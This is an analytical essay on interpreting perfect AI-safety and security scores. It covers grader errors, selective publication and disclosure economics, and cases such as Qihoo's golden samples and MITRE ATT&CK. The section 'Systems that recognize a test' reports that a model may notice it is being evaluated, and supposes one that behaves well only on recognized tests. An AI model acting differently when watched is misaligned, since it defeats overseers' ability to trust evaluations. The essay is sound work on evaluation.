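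Accuracy is even less useful when violations are rare. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), a grader checked 5,000 cases for harm, 146 of which were harmful according to human labels. It missed 76 of these and raised 233 false alarms, but it was still right in 94% of cases. A grader that called everything harmless would have been right 97% of the time and given every system a perfect score.

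Some graders are more likely to flag a safe response than to miss an unsafe one. The grader in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, missed only 3 of 186 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. False alarms make a system look less safe than it is and tend to prevent perfect scores, so a perfect score from this kind of grader deserves more trust than one from a lenient grader.

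In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test based on human rights, Grok, Gemini and a model called Fanar all missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. For Fanar, the ratio was about twenty to one. The study also found that one grader's safety filter stopped it from judging many of the worst cases. If testers drop ungraded responses from the total, they may remove the failures they were looking for.

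Statisticians can sometimes correct for a grader's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts a 1978 formula from epidemiology. Written in terms of violations, it is:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If a grader catches 50% of violations, wrongly flags 1% of safe responses and reports a 3% violation rate, the corrected rate is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.50 − 0.01), or about 4.1%. This correction doesn't help when the reported rate is zero. If the grader never flags safe responses, the corrected rate is also zero, however many violations the grader misses. If it sometimes flags them, the corrected rate is negative, which is impossible.

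The correction also becomes unstable when the grader is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction's variance grows with the inverse square of the formula's denominator, so the margin of error becomes about nine times wider if the denominator drops from 0.9 to 0.1. Testers also can't safely measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them everywhere, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that AI graders become unreliable when the attacks, models or data change.

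The simplest way to expose a lenient grader is to have people reread responses that it passed. In the example with a 5% violation rate and a 90% miss rate, a person who reread 60 of the 100 "safe" responses would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one violation. Testers can also mix known violations into the responses it grades and count how many it catches. Testing the grader on a known-bad system is less precise, because a single recorded failure proves that the grader can catch something, but it may have missed nine others.

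### Systems that recognize a test

A test can have fresh items, balanced scoring and a good grader and still mislead if the system behaves differently when tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned significantly more often than earlier models did that it might be in a test. Patterns of activity inside the model also appeared to differ enough between tests and real use to largely tell the two apart. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behavior so far, but considered the trend worth watching closely.

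A model can recognize a test without behaving differently. Test prompts may be tidier or more dramatic than ordinary requests, and a model's internal activity could reflect those differences without affecting its answers. Anthropic's finding is therefore a reason to investigate a perfect score but doesn't show that the score is false.

A large effect of test recognition would be hard to detect from the score alone. Suppose a system recognizes 90% of test items and behaves perfectly on them, but violates its policy on 5% of the rest. It would have a 61% chance of a perfect score on 100 items, the same as with the grader that misses 90% of violations. Here, though, rereading the responses to recognized items wouldn't reveal any violations, because those responses are safe. Nothing in Anthropic's summary suggests an effect this large.

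The telling sign would be a system that behaves differently in tests than in real use. To measure that difference fairly, a developer has to compare similar requests from both settings and grade them the same way. The gap between Trajectory Labs' zero and the harm in Anthropic's flagged sessions doesn't show such a difference, because the two studies counted different kinds of failure and covered different models.

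Developers can also check whether a model fails less often in test conversations where it mentions being tested. A perfect score leaves no failures to compare, so they have to make the test more realistic or look at real use.

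## What should a reader infer from results that were not published?

A sound, fresh, well-graded test can still mislead readers if the developer ran several tests and published only the one that went well. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the early 1980s, mostly in markets where sellers know more than buyers about their products. Their basic result is that, under the right conditions, buyers treat silence as bad news, so sellers disclose everything.

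### Why silence should count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. Only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples," a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer should assume that a box with no label is empty. Grossman showed that vagueness gains the seller nothing, even if the seller is a monopolist whose customers will never return and so has the most reason to mislead.

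The same reasoning applies to safety scores. Suppose three developers run the same test and find attack success rates of 0%, 10% and 14%. Readers know the three results but not which developer got which.

1. If nobody publishes, readers put every developer at the average, 8%. The developer with 0% looks better by publishing, so it does.
2. The two silent developers now average 12%, so the one with 10% gains by publishing too.
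3. Only one silent developer is left, and readers can work out that its rate is 14%. Staying silent no longer helps it.

Economists call this process unraveling, and it also applies to vague claims. If a vendor advertises that its product blocks "more than 99%" of attacks, a skeptical reader should assume the figure is barely above 99%, since a vendor whose product blocked 99.9% would probably have said so.

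Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but can't misreport it. If the buyer always accounts for the salesman's motives when interpreting what he reports, the salesman does best by revealing everything relevant. Milgrom acknowledged that this requires the buyer to be able to check both the product information and the statement "I have reported everything I know." A developer can prove what happened in one test by releasing the records, but it can't use them to prove that it ran no other tests.

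In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time to look at only a few of the results. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Similarly, if a developer ran ten tests and published only the three best scores, 97%, 95% and 92%, a reader can infer that the other seven were at most 92%. But if all three published scores are 100%, the reader can infer only that the others were at most 100%, which is true of any score.

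### Where unraveling stops

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists the conditions for unraveling. Among other things, quality has to run along a single scale, sellers have to know their own quality, and disclosure has to be free. Buyers have to know the range of quality on the market and draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. AI safety doesn't meet several of these conditions. Safety doesn't run along a single scale, as the item response studies showed, and a developer that hasn't run a test doesn't know what the result would have been.

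That last problem is enough to stop the process. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price if released but wouldn't affect the company's future earnings. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) describes the setup economists now associate with Dye's paper, in which some sellers have information and others have none. Buyers then can't tell a seller with bad news from one with no news.

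Suppose half of all developers never ran the attack test, and the other half ran it and got rates of 0%, 10% and 14% in equal numbers. The untested systems would have averaged 8%, like the tested ones. Developers with 0% still publish. Everyone else stays silent, and the silent group averages 9.6%. Developers with 10% stay silent because publishing would make them look slightly worse than that average, and silence makes developers with 14% look much better than they should. Untested developers look worse than they should, because readers assume a rate of 9.6% when their true average is 8%. In this example, developers with 10% stay silent whenever more than 40% of all developers have no result.

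Companies that sell tests may have little reason to remove this uncertainty. In Asseyer and Weksler's model, a profit-maximizing certifier chooses an arrangement in which only some sellers learn their quality, so the market gets only partial disclosure. A regulator that wanted the most transparency would choose a less precise test. Each certificate would reveal less, but more sellers would get certified, and buyers would learn more overall.

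The cost of disclosure has a similar effect. Dranove and Jin cite work from the early 1980s showing that when disclosure is expensive, only sellers above some level of quality disclose. They note that highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average ones don't. In the example with three tested developers, the one with 10% gains only two percentage points by publishing. If preparing and defending the result costs more than those two points are worth, that developer won't publish, and readers can't distinguish it from the one with 14%.

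A company can also withhold a good result because it fears having to publish a worse one later. Dranove and Jin mention this motive for sellers whose measured quality is unusually high and will probably fall. A developer with a perfect score is in that position, since its next score can't be higher.

Requiring sellers to publish everything may lead them to collect less information if collecting it is costly. Dranove and Jin's example is a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the findings. An AI developer under the same obligation could avoid tests it expected to fail.

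### Do people read silence skeptically?

Even if every developer had a result and could publish it for free, unraveling would still depend on the readers. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple laboratory game where a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so unraveling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about withheld information, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback.

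The senders were right to expect that silence would work. In the three-developer example, suppose a quarter of readers assume a silent developer has the worst rate, 14%, and the rest assume it has the average rate, 8%. The mean of their estimates is 9.5%, so a developer that cares about that mean would rather stay silent than publish a rate of 10%.

A player in a repeated laboratory game can find out what another player withheld and become more suspicious next time. Buyers of AI systems get less of this feedback, which is a bad sign for AI safety. They rarely see the withheld results, and may not be able to trace a later security failure to a test that the developer left out. But large buyers and regulators have more at stake than laboratory players, and they can ask for the missing results.

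Shoppers seem to distrust perfect review scores. *Too good to be true* (Maslowska, Malthouse and Bernritter, 2017) studied how the number of online reviews and their ratings affected sales. It used sales data from three online retailers, whereas much earlier research had asked people what they intended to buy. According to MarketingSherpa, a marketing publication, for most products the share of shoppers who bought rose with the star rating but leveled off or fell before the rating reached five stars. Malthouse told the publication that shoppers who see only five-star reviews suspect "some manipulation." Clifford's *Consumers View 5-Star Reviews as Too Good to Be True* reports that Northwestern University's Spiegel Research Center found that average ratings between 4.2 and 4.5 attracted shoppers most.

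These findings describe how shoppers behave but don't show whether they are right. A perfect average is much easier to keep over five reviews than over 500, so some shoppers may be reacting to the small number of reviews rather than to the perfect score. Product ratings also combine the opinions of customers with different tastes, and a few complaints suggest that the reviews are real. A safety score usually comes from one organization running one test, and its failures aren't differences of taste. Nobody should prefer a system because attackers succeed against it 10% of the time. The sales data show only that people can become suspicious of perfect results when they know someone could have manipulated them. They don't show whether buyers of AI systems react the same way.

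### One perfect result out of ten

Suppose a bad system has a 10% chance of a perfect score on any one test suite, and a good system has a 40% chance. If the developer runs one suite and publishes the result whatever it is, a perfect score is four times as likely from a good system as from a bad one. This number, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the evidence favors the good system. A reader who was 50% confident that the system is good should now be 80% confident.

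Now suppose the developer runs ten suites and publishes one perfect result if it gets any. If the results are independent, the chances that it has one to publish are:

- Good system: 1 − 0.6¹⁰ = 0.994
- Bad system: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.651

The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.5, so the reader's confidence should rise only to 60%. The published score is the same in both cases and may be reported accurately.

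A reader who knew about the other nine suites could reach a very different conclusion. If exactly one suite out of ten came back perfect, the chance of that is 4% for a good system and 39% for a bad one. The right conclusion therefore depends on what the reader thinks the developer would have published:

| Reader's assumption | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the system is good |
|---|---|---|
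| The developer ran one suite | 4 | 80% |
| It ran ten and would publish only one perfect result, however many it had | 1.5 | 60% |
| It ran ten and would publish every perfect result | 0.1 | 9% |

The last row applies Grossman and Milgrom's logic. The developer would have published any other perfect results, so the nine missing results must have been worse. Readers can infer this only if they know that the other suites exist. Otherwise, their estimate stays at 80%.

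The 60% also depends on developers of good and bad systems searching equally hard. If the developer of a bad system runs 20 suites and the developer of a good one runs two, the bad system has an 88% chance of producing a perfect result to publish and the good one has a 64% chance. One published perfect score should then lower confidence from 50% to 42%. A developer that stops at its first perfect result has some reason to search longer when its system is bad, because a bad system needs ten suites on average to produce one and a good system needs 2.5. Readers could correct for this if they knew how many suites the developer had needed. A perfect result on the first suite has a likelihood ratio of 4, but a first perfect result on the fifth suite has a ratio of 0.8, which counts slightly against the system.

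Real test results aren't independent, which weakens the effect of selective publication. If a system either passed all ten suites or failed all ten, publishing just one result would hide nothing, and the likelihood ratio would stay at 4. Selective publication misleads readers most when results vary widely between suites, as the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 did between coding and computer use.

Selective publication also distorts large tests less than small ones, as long as the tests are sound. If a developer had secretly commissioned ten tests of 720 independent attempts and published only a clean one, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would rise only from 0.42% to 0.73%, because a system with a failure rate above 0.73% would have less than a 5% chance of even one clean test in ten. (Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this with the test by Trajectory Labs.) But if one suite in ten is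 defective and passes everything, a developer that runs ten has a 65% chance of including at least one defective suite, however large the suites are.

### What AI developers leave out

The clearest evidence of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes. People enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate vision leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

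To see how much a second try could help, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about plus or minus 20 points, so the gap was well within chance, but a company that could discard the lower score would have gained four places without improving its model. They also entered two versions of a larger model that had both reached the final round of internal selection, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

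With 27 entries, luck can raise the highest score further. If 27 identical models each had a margin of error of 20 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues' simulation also showed gains from multiple entries, but the paper is inconsistent about their size, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 versions in another.

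Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private models' scores, so they measured how many versions Meta tested but not how much Meta gained. Some of the gain from choosing among versions is also real, because one version may actually be better. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site, and their investigation grew out of a complaint about how seldom users saw one of Cohere's models. The rankings measure what users like, not safety, but a developer could also run a safety suite on several candidate models and release the one with the fewest failures. That would be a sensible way to choose a model, but the winning score would make the model look safer than it is.

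Developers can also choose among tests. *HELM Safety*, a Stanford project (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), checked whether the model's developer or the benchmark's creators had published results for 24 prominent models on five safety benchmarks. Of the 120 model-benchmark pairs, 17 had a current result, 9 had one for an earlier version of the model, and 94 had none. Thirteen models had no results at all, including GPT-4o and all three versions of Llama 3.1.

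These models are now old, so the table can't be used to judge current practice, but it does show how much choice developers had. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and others had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. With so many benchmarks available and no agreement on which to use, readers are unlikely to notice a missing result.

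Developers also often leave out results for the model without safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should test what a model can do without its safeguards as well as how it behaves with them. OpenAI had reported both for o1. Anthropic had reported tests for dangerous capabilities on versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused, but not how well the safeguards worked. Google had reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1.

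A small experiment by Bowen and colleagues shows why readers need to know both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how much it knows. They tested four models on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with fewer than 15% of the requests, but o1 had answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, compared with 45% for Gemini. If someone found a way around the safeguards, o1 would be more useful to them, and a reader who saw only the compliance rates wouldn't know it. GPT-4o scored about the same as o1 on the chemistry questions but complied with half of the requests. Bowen and colleagues presented this as a demonstration, not a formal evaluation, and all four models are now out of date.

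A perfect score with safeguards on does not show how the model would score without them. Anthropic's July 2026 card reported both figures for browser attacks on Opus 5.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers a much wider range of disclosures, scoring developers out of 100 on what they reveal about subjects such as training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies revealed least about their training data and computing power. According to Stanford University (2025), the 13 companies fell into three groups, averaging about 75, 35 and 15, and IBM scored highest.

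The drop in the average probably overstates the decline. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators. It also added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The added companies can't explain why Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31, although the new indicators may explain some of that drop. Seven companies submitted their own reports and the index team wrote the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Anthropic was among those six even though it publishes detailed system cards, so a company that doesn't submit a report may still disclose information elsewhere.

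The index shows that unraveling hasn't happened, but it doesn't show that any company hid a bad safety result. If buyers punished silence as severely as the theory assumes, the companies in the middle group would have a strong reason to disclose more, and only the worst would stay quiet. Stanford HAI concluded that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, rather than on industry-wide incentives.

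### When a gap is innocent

Many results are missing for reasons other than poor scores. Testing costs money, especially when experts have to build attacks by hand or people have to grade long conversations. But cost is a weak explanation for the largest gaps in the HELM Safety table. One of its benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests, has only 100 prompts, yet 20 of the 24 models had no result on it, current or outdated. Kaiyom and colleagues then ran all five benchmarks on all 24 models themselves. Outsiders with access to a model can fill in missing results this way if the test is public, but not if it exists only inside the company.

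Some details are also too dangerous to publish. A prompt that reliably extracts weapon instructions, or a full description of an attack that still works, would help attackers. This justifies withholding the prompt or the method, but usually not the existence of the test or the number of failures. Bowen and colleagues suggest that developers should at least disclose whether a model has crossed a danger threshold set in advance, and that government agencies should be able to test models without their safeguards. Either would give outsiders some information without publishing the dangerous material.

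A developer may also drop a test because every good model passes it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) found no reported scores on two older tests of knowledge and mathematics for any of the four leading models it surveyed, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The reported scores for India's Sarvam-105B were 90.6 and 98.6. A reader who took missing scores as a sign of poor results would conclude that the Indian model was ahead. But on a much harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 5 scored 64.7 and Sarvam-105B scored 11.2.

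These were capability tests, but developers also retire saturated safety tests, as Anthropic did with Agent Red Teaming. Agarwal and Jain caution that "not reported" may mean the developer didn't run the test, ran it and kept the result private, or had a model to which it didn't apply, and public records don't show which.

How far a missing result should lower a reader's confidence that a system is good depends on how often good systems lack that result too. Suppose the result is missing for 90% of bad systems and 60% of good ones, because most developers don't run the test. Its absence should then lower a reader's confidence from 50% to 40%. If it were missing for only 10% of good systems, its absence should lower that confidence to 10%. A missing result is therefore much more worrying on a test that nearly everyone reports than on an obscure one. It is more worrying still if the developer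 reported the test for its previous model, the scores were well below the maximum, and the developer left the test out of the new system card without explanation.

The Trajectory Labs test left out Claude Opus 4.7, the model used to tune the attacks. The attacks' success rate against that model would have been unfairly high, which is a good reason not to compare it with the rates for the other models. But that rate would have shown how well the attacks worked against at least one Claude model, and Anthropic could have published it with a caveat.

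## What do "100%" claims for security products show?

Grossman's seller and any buyer who opens the box can count the apples, but security products are harder to judge. A company that installs one and goes a year without a known breach has learned little. The product may have stopped every attack, nobody may have attacked, or an intruder may be inside the network unnoticed. Attackers also study popular products and change their methods, so a product that worked last year can fail this year even if it hasn't changed. Security vendors were nonetheless advertising perfect scores long before Anthropic reported a zero for auto mode.

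### Lemons or silver bullets?

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked out what can happen when only the seller knows a product's quality. His example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. Suppose owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $20,000, with every value equally common, and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. Every car ought to be sold. But at a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $5,000 on average to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so no sensible buyer pays $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, the better cars leave the market and the average value falls again. The same problem arises at any price, so no cars are sold.

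Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract this, including guarantees, brand names and professional licenses. A test laboratory's certificate for an antivirus product works similarly because it lets buyers rely on someone other than the seller.

Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, argued that security doesn't fit Akerlof's model because the seller doesn't know the product's quality either. For example, the owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps when switched on, but not that it prevents burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test it wouldn't settle this, because the owner can't tell whether that burglar is competent, honest or typical. Even a real burglary is weak evidence about the next one, since the next burglar will look for a different gap. Grigg called products sold under these conditions silver bullets.

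He also wrote down the calculation that a buyer would like to make. If a breach costs C on average and has probability p, and a product cuts the cost by a share S and the probability by a share s, the expected benefit is:

C × p × (S + s − S × s)

If there is a 10% chance of a $1 million breach, a product that halves the probability and cuts the cost by a fifth is worth $60,000. But neither side knows S or s, and attackers are working to reduce both. A laboratory detection score measures how the product handled the attacks in the test. It doesn't estimate s, which depends on what real attackers do after they encounter the product.

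Grigg thought that buyers in this position choose products mainly to avoid blame. A firm that suffers a breach while using an unusual product looks careless, and its competitors will point that out, so firms buy what everybody else buys. If he is right, a "100%" headline is useful whatever it measures, because the manager who approved the purchase can cite it after something goes wrong.

Grigg offered his theory as a hypothesis and supported it mostly with anecdotes. A survey described in Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) found that nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. That fits the view that buyers don't know how well security products work but, as the post acknowledges, it doesn't help decide whether sellers know.

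What a "100%" claim shows probably depends on the question being asked. No vendor can know how its product will perform against an attack that nobody has invented yet. But vendors do know how they configured the product they sent to the laboratory, which buyers usually don't know.

### The antivirus that customers didn't get

In 2015 three antivirus laboratories, AV-Comparatives in Austria, AV-TEST in Germany and Virus Bulletin in Britain, revoked all the certifications and rankings they had given that year to Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company. Its product contained four detection engines. According to the laboratories' joint statement, every version Qihoo submitted for testing had an engine licensed from the Romanian firm Bitdefender switched on and Qihoo's own engine, QVM, switched off. As far as the laboratories could tell, the versions generally available in Qihoo's main markets had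 the opposite settings. Their test data indicated that customers therefore got considerably less protection and probably more false alarms.

Customers could have turned on the Bitdefender engine themselves, but most people never change the settings, so most tests use a product's defaults. Qihoo had also adjusted other settings for the tests, including one that sent the product's online lookups to servers closer to the laboratories.

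Qihoo denied manipulating anything. According to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*, the company said it had clearly declared the configuration when it submitted the software. It said the public version used its own engine because most of its users had phones with little computing power, while the laboratory version used a third-party engine "to satisfy lab conditions." It called the laboratories' standards outdated and stopped taking part in their tests. The laboratories said Qihoo had confirmed the difference in engines only after several requests. Both sides agree that laboratories and ordinary users had different engines running.

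Qihoo accused two Chinese rivals, Baidu and Tencent, of similar conduct. The laboratories found markers bearing the names of test laboratories in both companies' products, and similar ones in Qihoo's. But they saw no significant advantage from the markers in the rivals' products, and accepted both companies' explanations. AV-TEST then announced strong evidence against another company, which it didn't name. That company's product skipped certain files and processes that it recognized by name, which improved its results in speed tests. AV-TEST warned in the announcement that this shortcut could itself be a security risk. *Revealed*, an account of the affair by the security blogger Graham Cluley, reproduces the announcement.

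The case is a useful warning for readers of AI safety scores because the laboratories' scores may have been accurate for the software they tested, and nobody accused them of miscounting. Downloading the software from the vendor's website might not have revealed the difference, since some of the versions with Bitdefender enabled came from seemingly public parts of Qihoo's own sites, so testers have to get the product the way an ordinary customer in the main market gets it.

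### Rules for a fair test

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and laboratories, writes rules for antivirus tests. Its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) calls a product prepared specially for a test and not distributed to ordinary users a "golden sample." A vendor with "participant" status in a test must disclose any material difference between the tested product and the one a typical customer gets, as well as any feature that treats test cases differently because of file names or folders that testers are known to use. All vendors in a test, participants or not, must not change a product during the test to influence the result.

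Testers must send vendors a test plan at least five business days before starting, treat all products equally no matter who commissioned the test, and keep evidence for their conclusions. When they publish, they must say who funded the test and what other services they sell to vendors. If the party that commissioned the test also chose the malware samples, or if a vendor had seen the samples beforehand, the report should say so.

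These rules would answer several questions that a bare percentage leaves unanswered, but they have gaps. AMTSO states that its standard doesn't assure the accuracy of results. The disclosure duties bind only participants, and a test can comply even if no vendor becomes one. AMTSO confirmed the compliance of a test published in August 2026 that covered eight Windows security products. Only Avast and Avira had participant status, according to AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026). The other six vendors, including Microsoft and Bitdefender, gave no attestations under the standard, though they may have worked with the laboratory in other ways.

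The rules also do little about selective disclosure. AMTSO doesn't certify private tests, which a vendor can commission and never mention. Under the 2019 version, if a tester withdraws a test from the certification process and never publishes it, AMTSO removes the test plan and the original notice from its website. Readers would need a public list of these unpublished tests to interpret the published ones.

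AMTSO has now started on AI. AMTSO (2026) announced its first guidelines for testing products that protect AI agents in June.

### A test without a winner

The best-known source of "100%" claims in corporate security is the ATT&CK Evaluations, which the American nonprofit MITRE has run since 2019. ATT&CK is MITRE's public catalog of hacking techniques. In each evaluation, MITRE's staff imitate real attackers' methods, step by step, on computers protected by a vendor's product and record what the product detects. SC Media's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations results bared* reports that the 2025 round imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal hacking group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-backed one. That round was the first to include an attack on cloud systems.

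MITRE divides each attack into many sub-steps and categorizes the product's response to each one. The lowest category is "none," which means the attacker's action succeeded and the product raised no alert. The next three categories are "general" alerts, which flag something suspicious; "tactic" alerts, which identify what the attacker is trying to achieve; and "technique" alerts, which identify how. All three count toward a total called analytic coverage. MITRE also notes whether a detection arrived late, or only after the vendor had changed the product's configuration during the test.

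MITRE doesn't rank vendors. It says that organizations should use the results to decide which products address their own gaps. Three invented products show why a single ranking would be hard to defend:

| Product | Sub-steps with any alert | Sub-steps with the technique identified | Any alert, before configuration changes | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 70% | 85% | 30% |
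| B | 97% | 95% | 92% | 10% |
| C | 90% | 80% | 90% | 0% |

Product A's vendor can advertise 100% detection, B's can advertise the most precise alerts, and C's can advertise no false alarms, and all three claims would be true. Product A is arguably the worst of the three despite its perfect detection score. A company with a large security team might prefer B, and one with nobody to investigate false alarms might prefer C.

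MITRE does not rank the vendors it evaluates, so vendors promote their own interpretations of the results. TechSpective's *Who Wins the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2022) named Cybereason the winner, crediting it with the best results in the history of the evaluations and "no spin or creative manipulation." The article advised readers to look at MITRE's own results instead of vendors' marketing, but it also invited them to a Cybereason webinar. After the 2025 round, Sophos reported "Zero misses," meaning that none of its results fell into the lowest category. That is a weaker claim than identifying every technique, although Sophos did explain the categories and note the lack of a ranking.

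Palo Alto Networks made a much stronger claim for its product Cortex XDR, saying that in two successive evaluations it had identified the attacker's technique in 100% of cases, with no delays and no configuration changes. Those details rule out most of the generous interpretations that a vaguer "100%" relies on. The result still covers only the attacks that MITRE chose to imitate. The steps within one attack also aren't independent, since recognizing an intruder early may make the later steps easier to interpret.

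Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, doesn't think buyers should trust any of these claims. In comments reported by SecurityWeek, she said that a vendor claiming 100% was probably doing at least one of three things: showing only the results that suited it, switching on settings that would be unrealistic in a workplace, or treating the exercise as a competition instead of a chance to improve the product. The second can apply even to a vendor that changes nothing during the test, because its settings may have been unrealistic from the start. But Mellen was describing what is likely in general, and her remarks aren't evidence that Palo Alto Networks did any of this.

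### The price of catching everything

Unrealistic settings matter because a product can detect every attack by raising an alarm about everything, just as an AI model can get a perfect safety score by refusing all requests. Suppose a company's computers produce a million harmless events and ten malicious ones each day. A product that catches all ten but also flags 1% of the harmless events will raise 10,010 alarms, of which ten are real. A product that catches nine and flags one harmless event in 100,000 will raise about 19. A small security team can investigate 19 alarms a day, so the second product may well stop more attacks despite its lower score.

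Antivirus laboratories have long measured both detection and false alarms. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2015* (2015), published as an appendix to a detection test, explains that a product's reliability matters as well as its ability to detect malware, and that no product is free of false alarms.

MITRE's 2024 round imitated ransomware and North Korean malware. William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said that some vendors "had higher false-positive rates than detection rates," MITRE reports. If both figures are shares of the actions tested, a harmless action was more likely than a malicious one to set off an alarm in those vendors' products. By Bayes' rule, an alarm would then be weak evidence that the action was harmless. For the 2025 round, MITRE changed the detection test to give more weight to precise alerts that security staff can act on.

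### Three large vendors leave

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks took part in MITRE's 2024 evaluations but withdrew from the 2025 round. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* reports that Microsoft announced its decision in June and the other two confirmed theirs on September 12. It calls Microsoft's decision particularly surprising because the company had promoted its result.

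All three companies gave similar reasons for withdrawing. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, wrote that withdrawing would let Microsoft focus its resources on new products and on its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks also wanted their engineers to do other work.

The number of vendors taking part in MITRE's evaluations fell from 30 in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Techzine. Only eight of the 19 vendors from 2024 returned in 2025, according to MITRE's lists.

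A skeptic could instead attribute the withdrawals to the motive for silence that Dranove and Jin describe. A vendor that has twice scored 100% has reason to fear a worse result next time, especially when the organizers have just made the scoring stricter about false alarms. But nothing in the companies' statements confirms this, and taking part does require resources. CrowdStrike, another large vendor, was missing from the 2024 list and returned in 2025, so a year's absence doesn't have to mean that a company is avoiding the test permanently. Whatever the motive, buyers can no longer compare the current versions of three major products with their rivals under the same attack.

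MITRE has continued the program. For 2026, it promised more dialogue with vendors and continued "transparency, consistency, and rigor." In May, Field Effect (2026), a Canadian security company, announced it would take part in that year's evaluations.

Even the departing companies praised the tests. Selvaraj called them "instrumental in helping us improve our products," and SentinelOne credited them with helping vendors advance. Both may have been polite because they were leaving, and neither gave a figure for the improvement. Still, the claim is plausible, since a vendor that learns exactly which sub-steps its product missed can fix those gaps before a real attacker finds them. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* adds that the tests help buyers, because security products can be a "black box" and outside tests with shared data show some of how they work.

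A top score can therefore give buyers evidence that a brochure can't, if the product catches steps that competing products miss, with ordinary settings and few false alarms. Mellen's advice is sound for a headline that gives only "100%," but it goes too far if it leads buyers to ignore the detailed results, which MITRE publishes and anyone can check.

### When authorities ask for the evidence

Authorities that police advertising have begun to examine AI vendors' claims. In the United States, a company must have evidence for a factual claim about its product before using that claim in advertising. An authority can therefore act against an unsupported safety or accuracy figure without first establishing the correct one.

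In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, sued Evolv Technologies, a maker of AI-based weapon scanners for schools and other buildings. The dispute was over general claims in Evolv's advertising rather than a detection percentage. Evolv had said its scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items, and do so more accurately than metal detectors. The FTC alleged that these claims were false or unsupported. It said the scanners had missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife later used in a stabbing in October 2022, while setting off alarms for laptops, binders and water bottles. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about what its products detect and let certain schools cancel their contracts. Evolv admitted no wrongdoing and said the FTC had challenged its past marketing, not the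 fundamental effectiveness of its technology.

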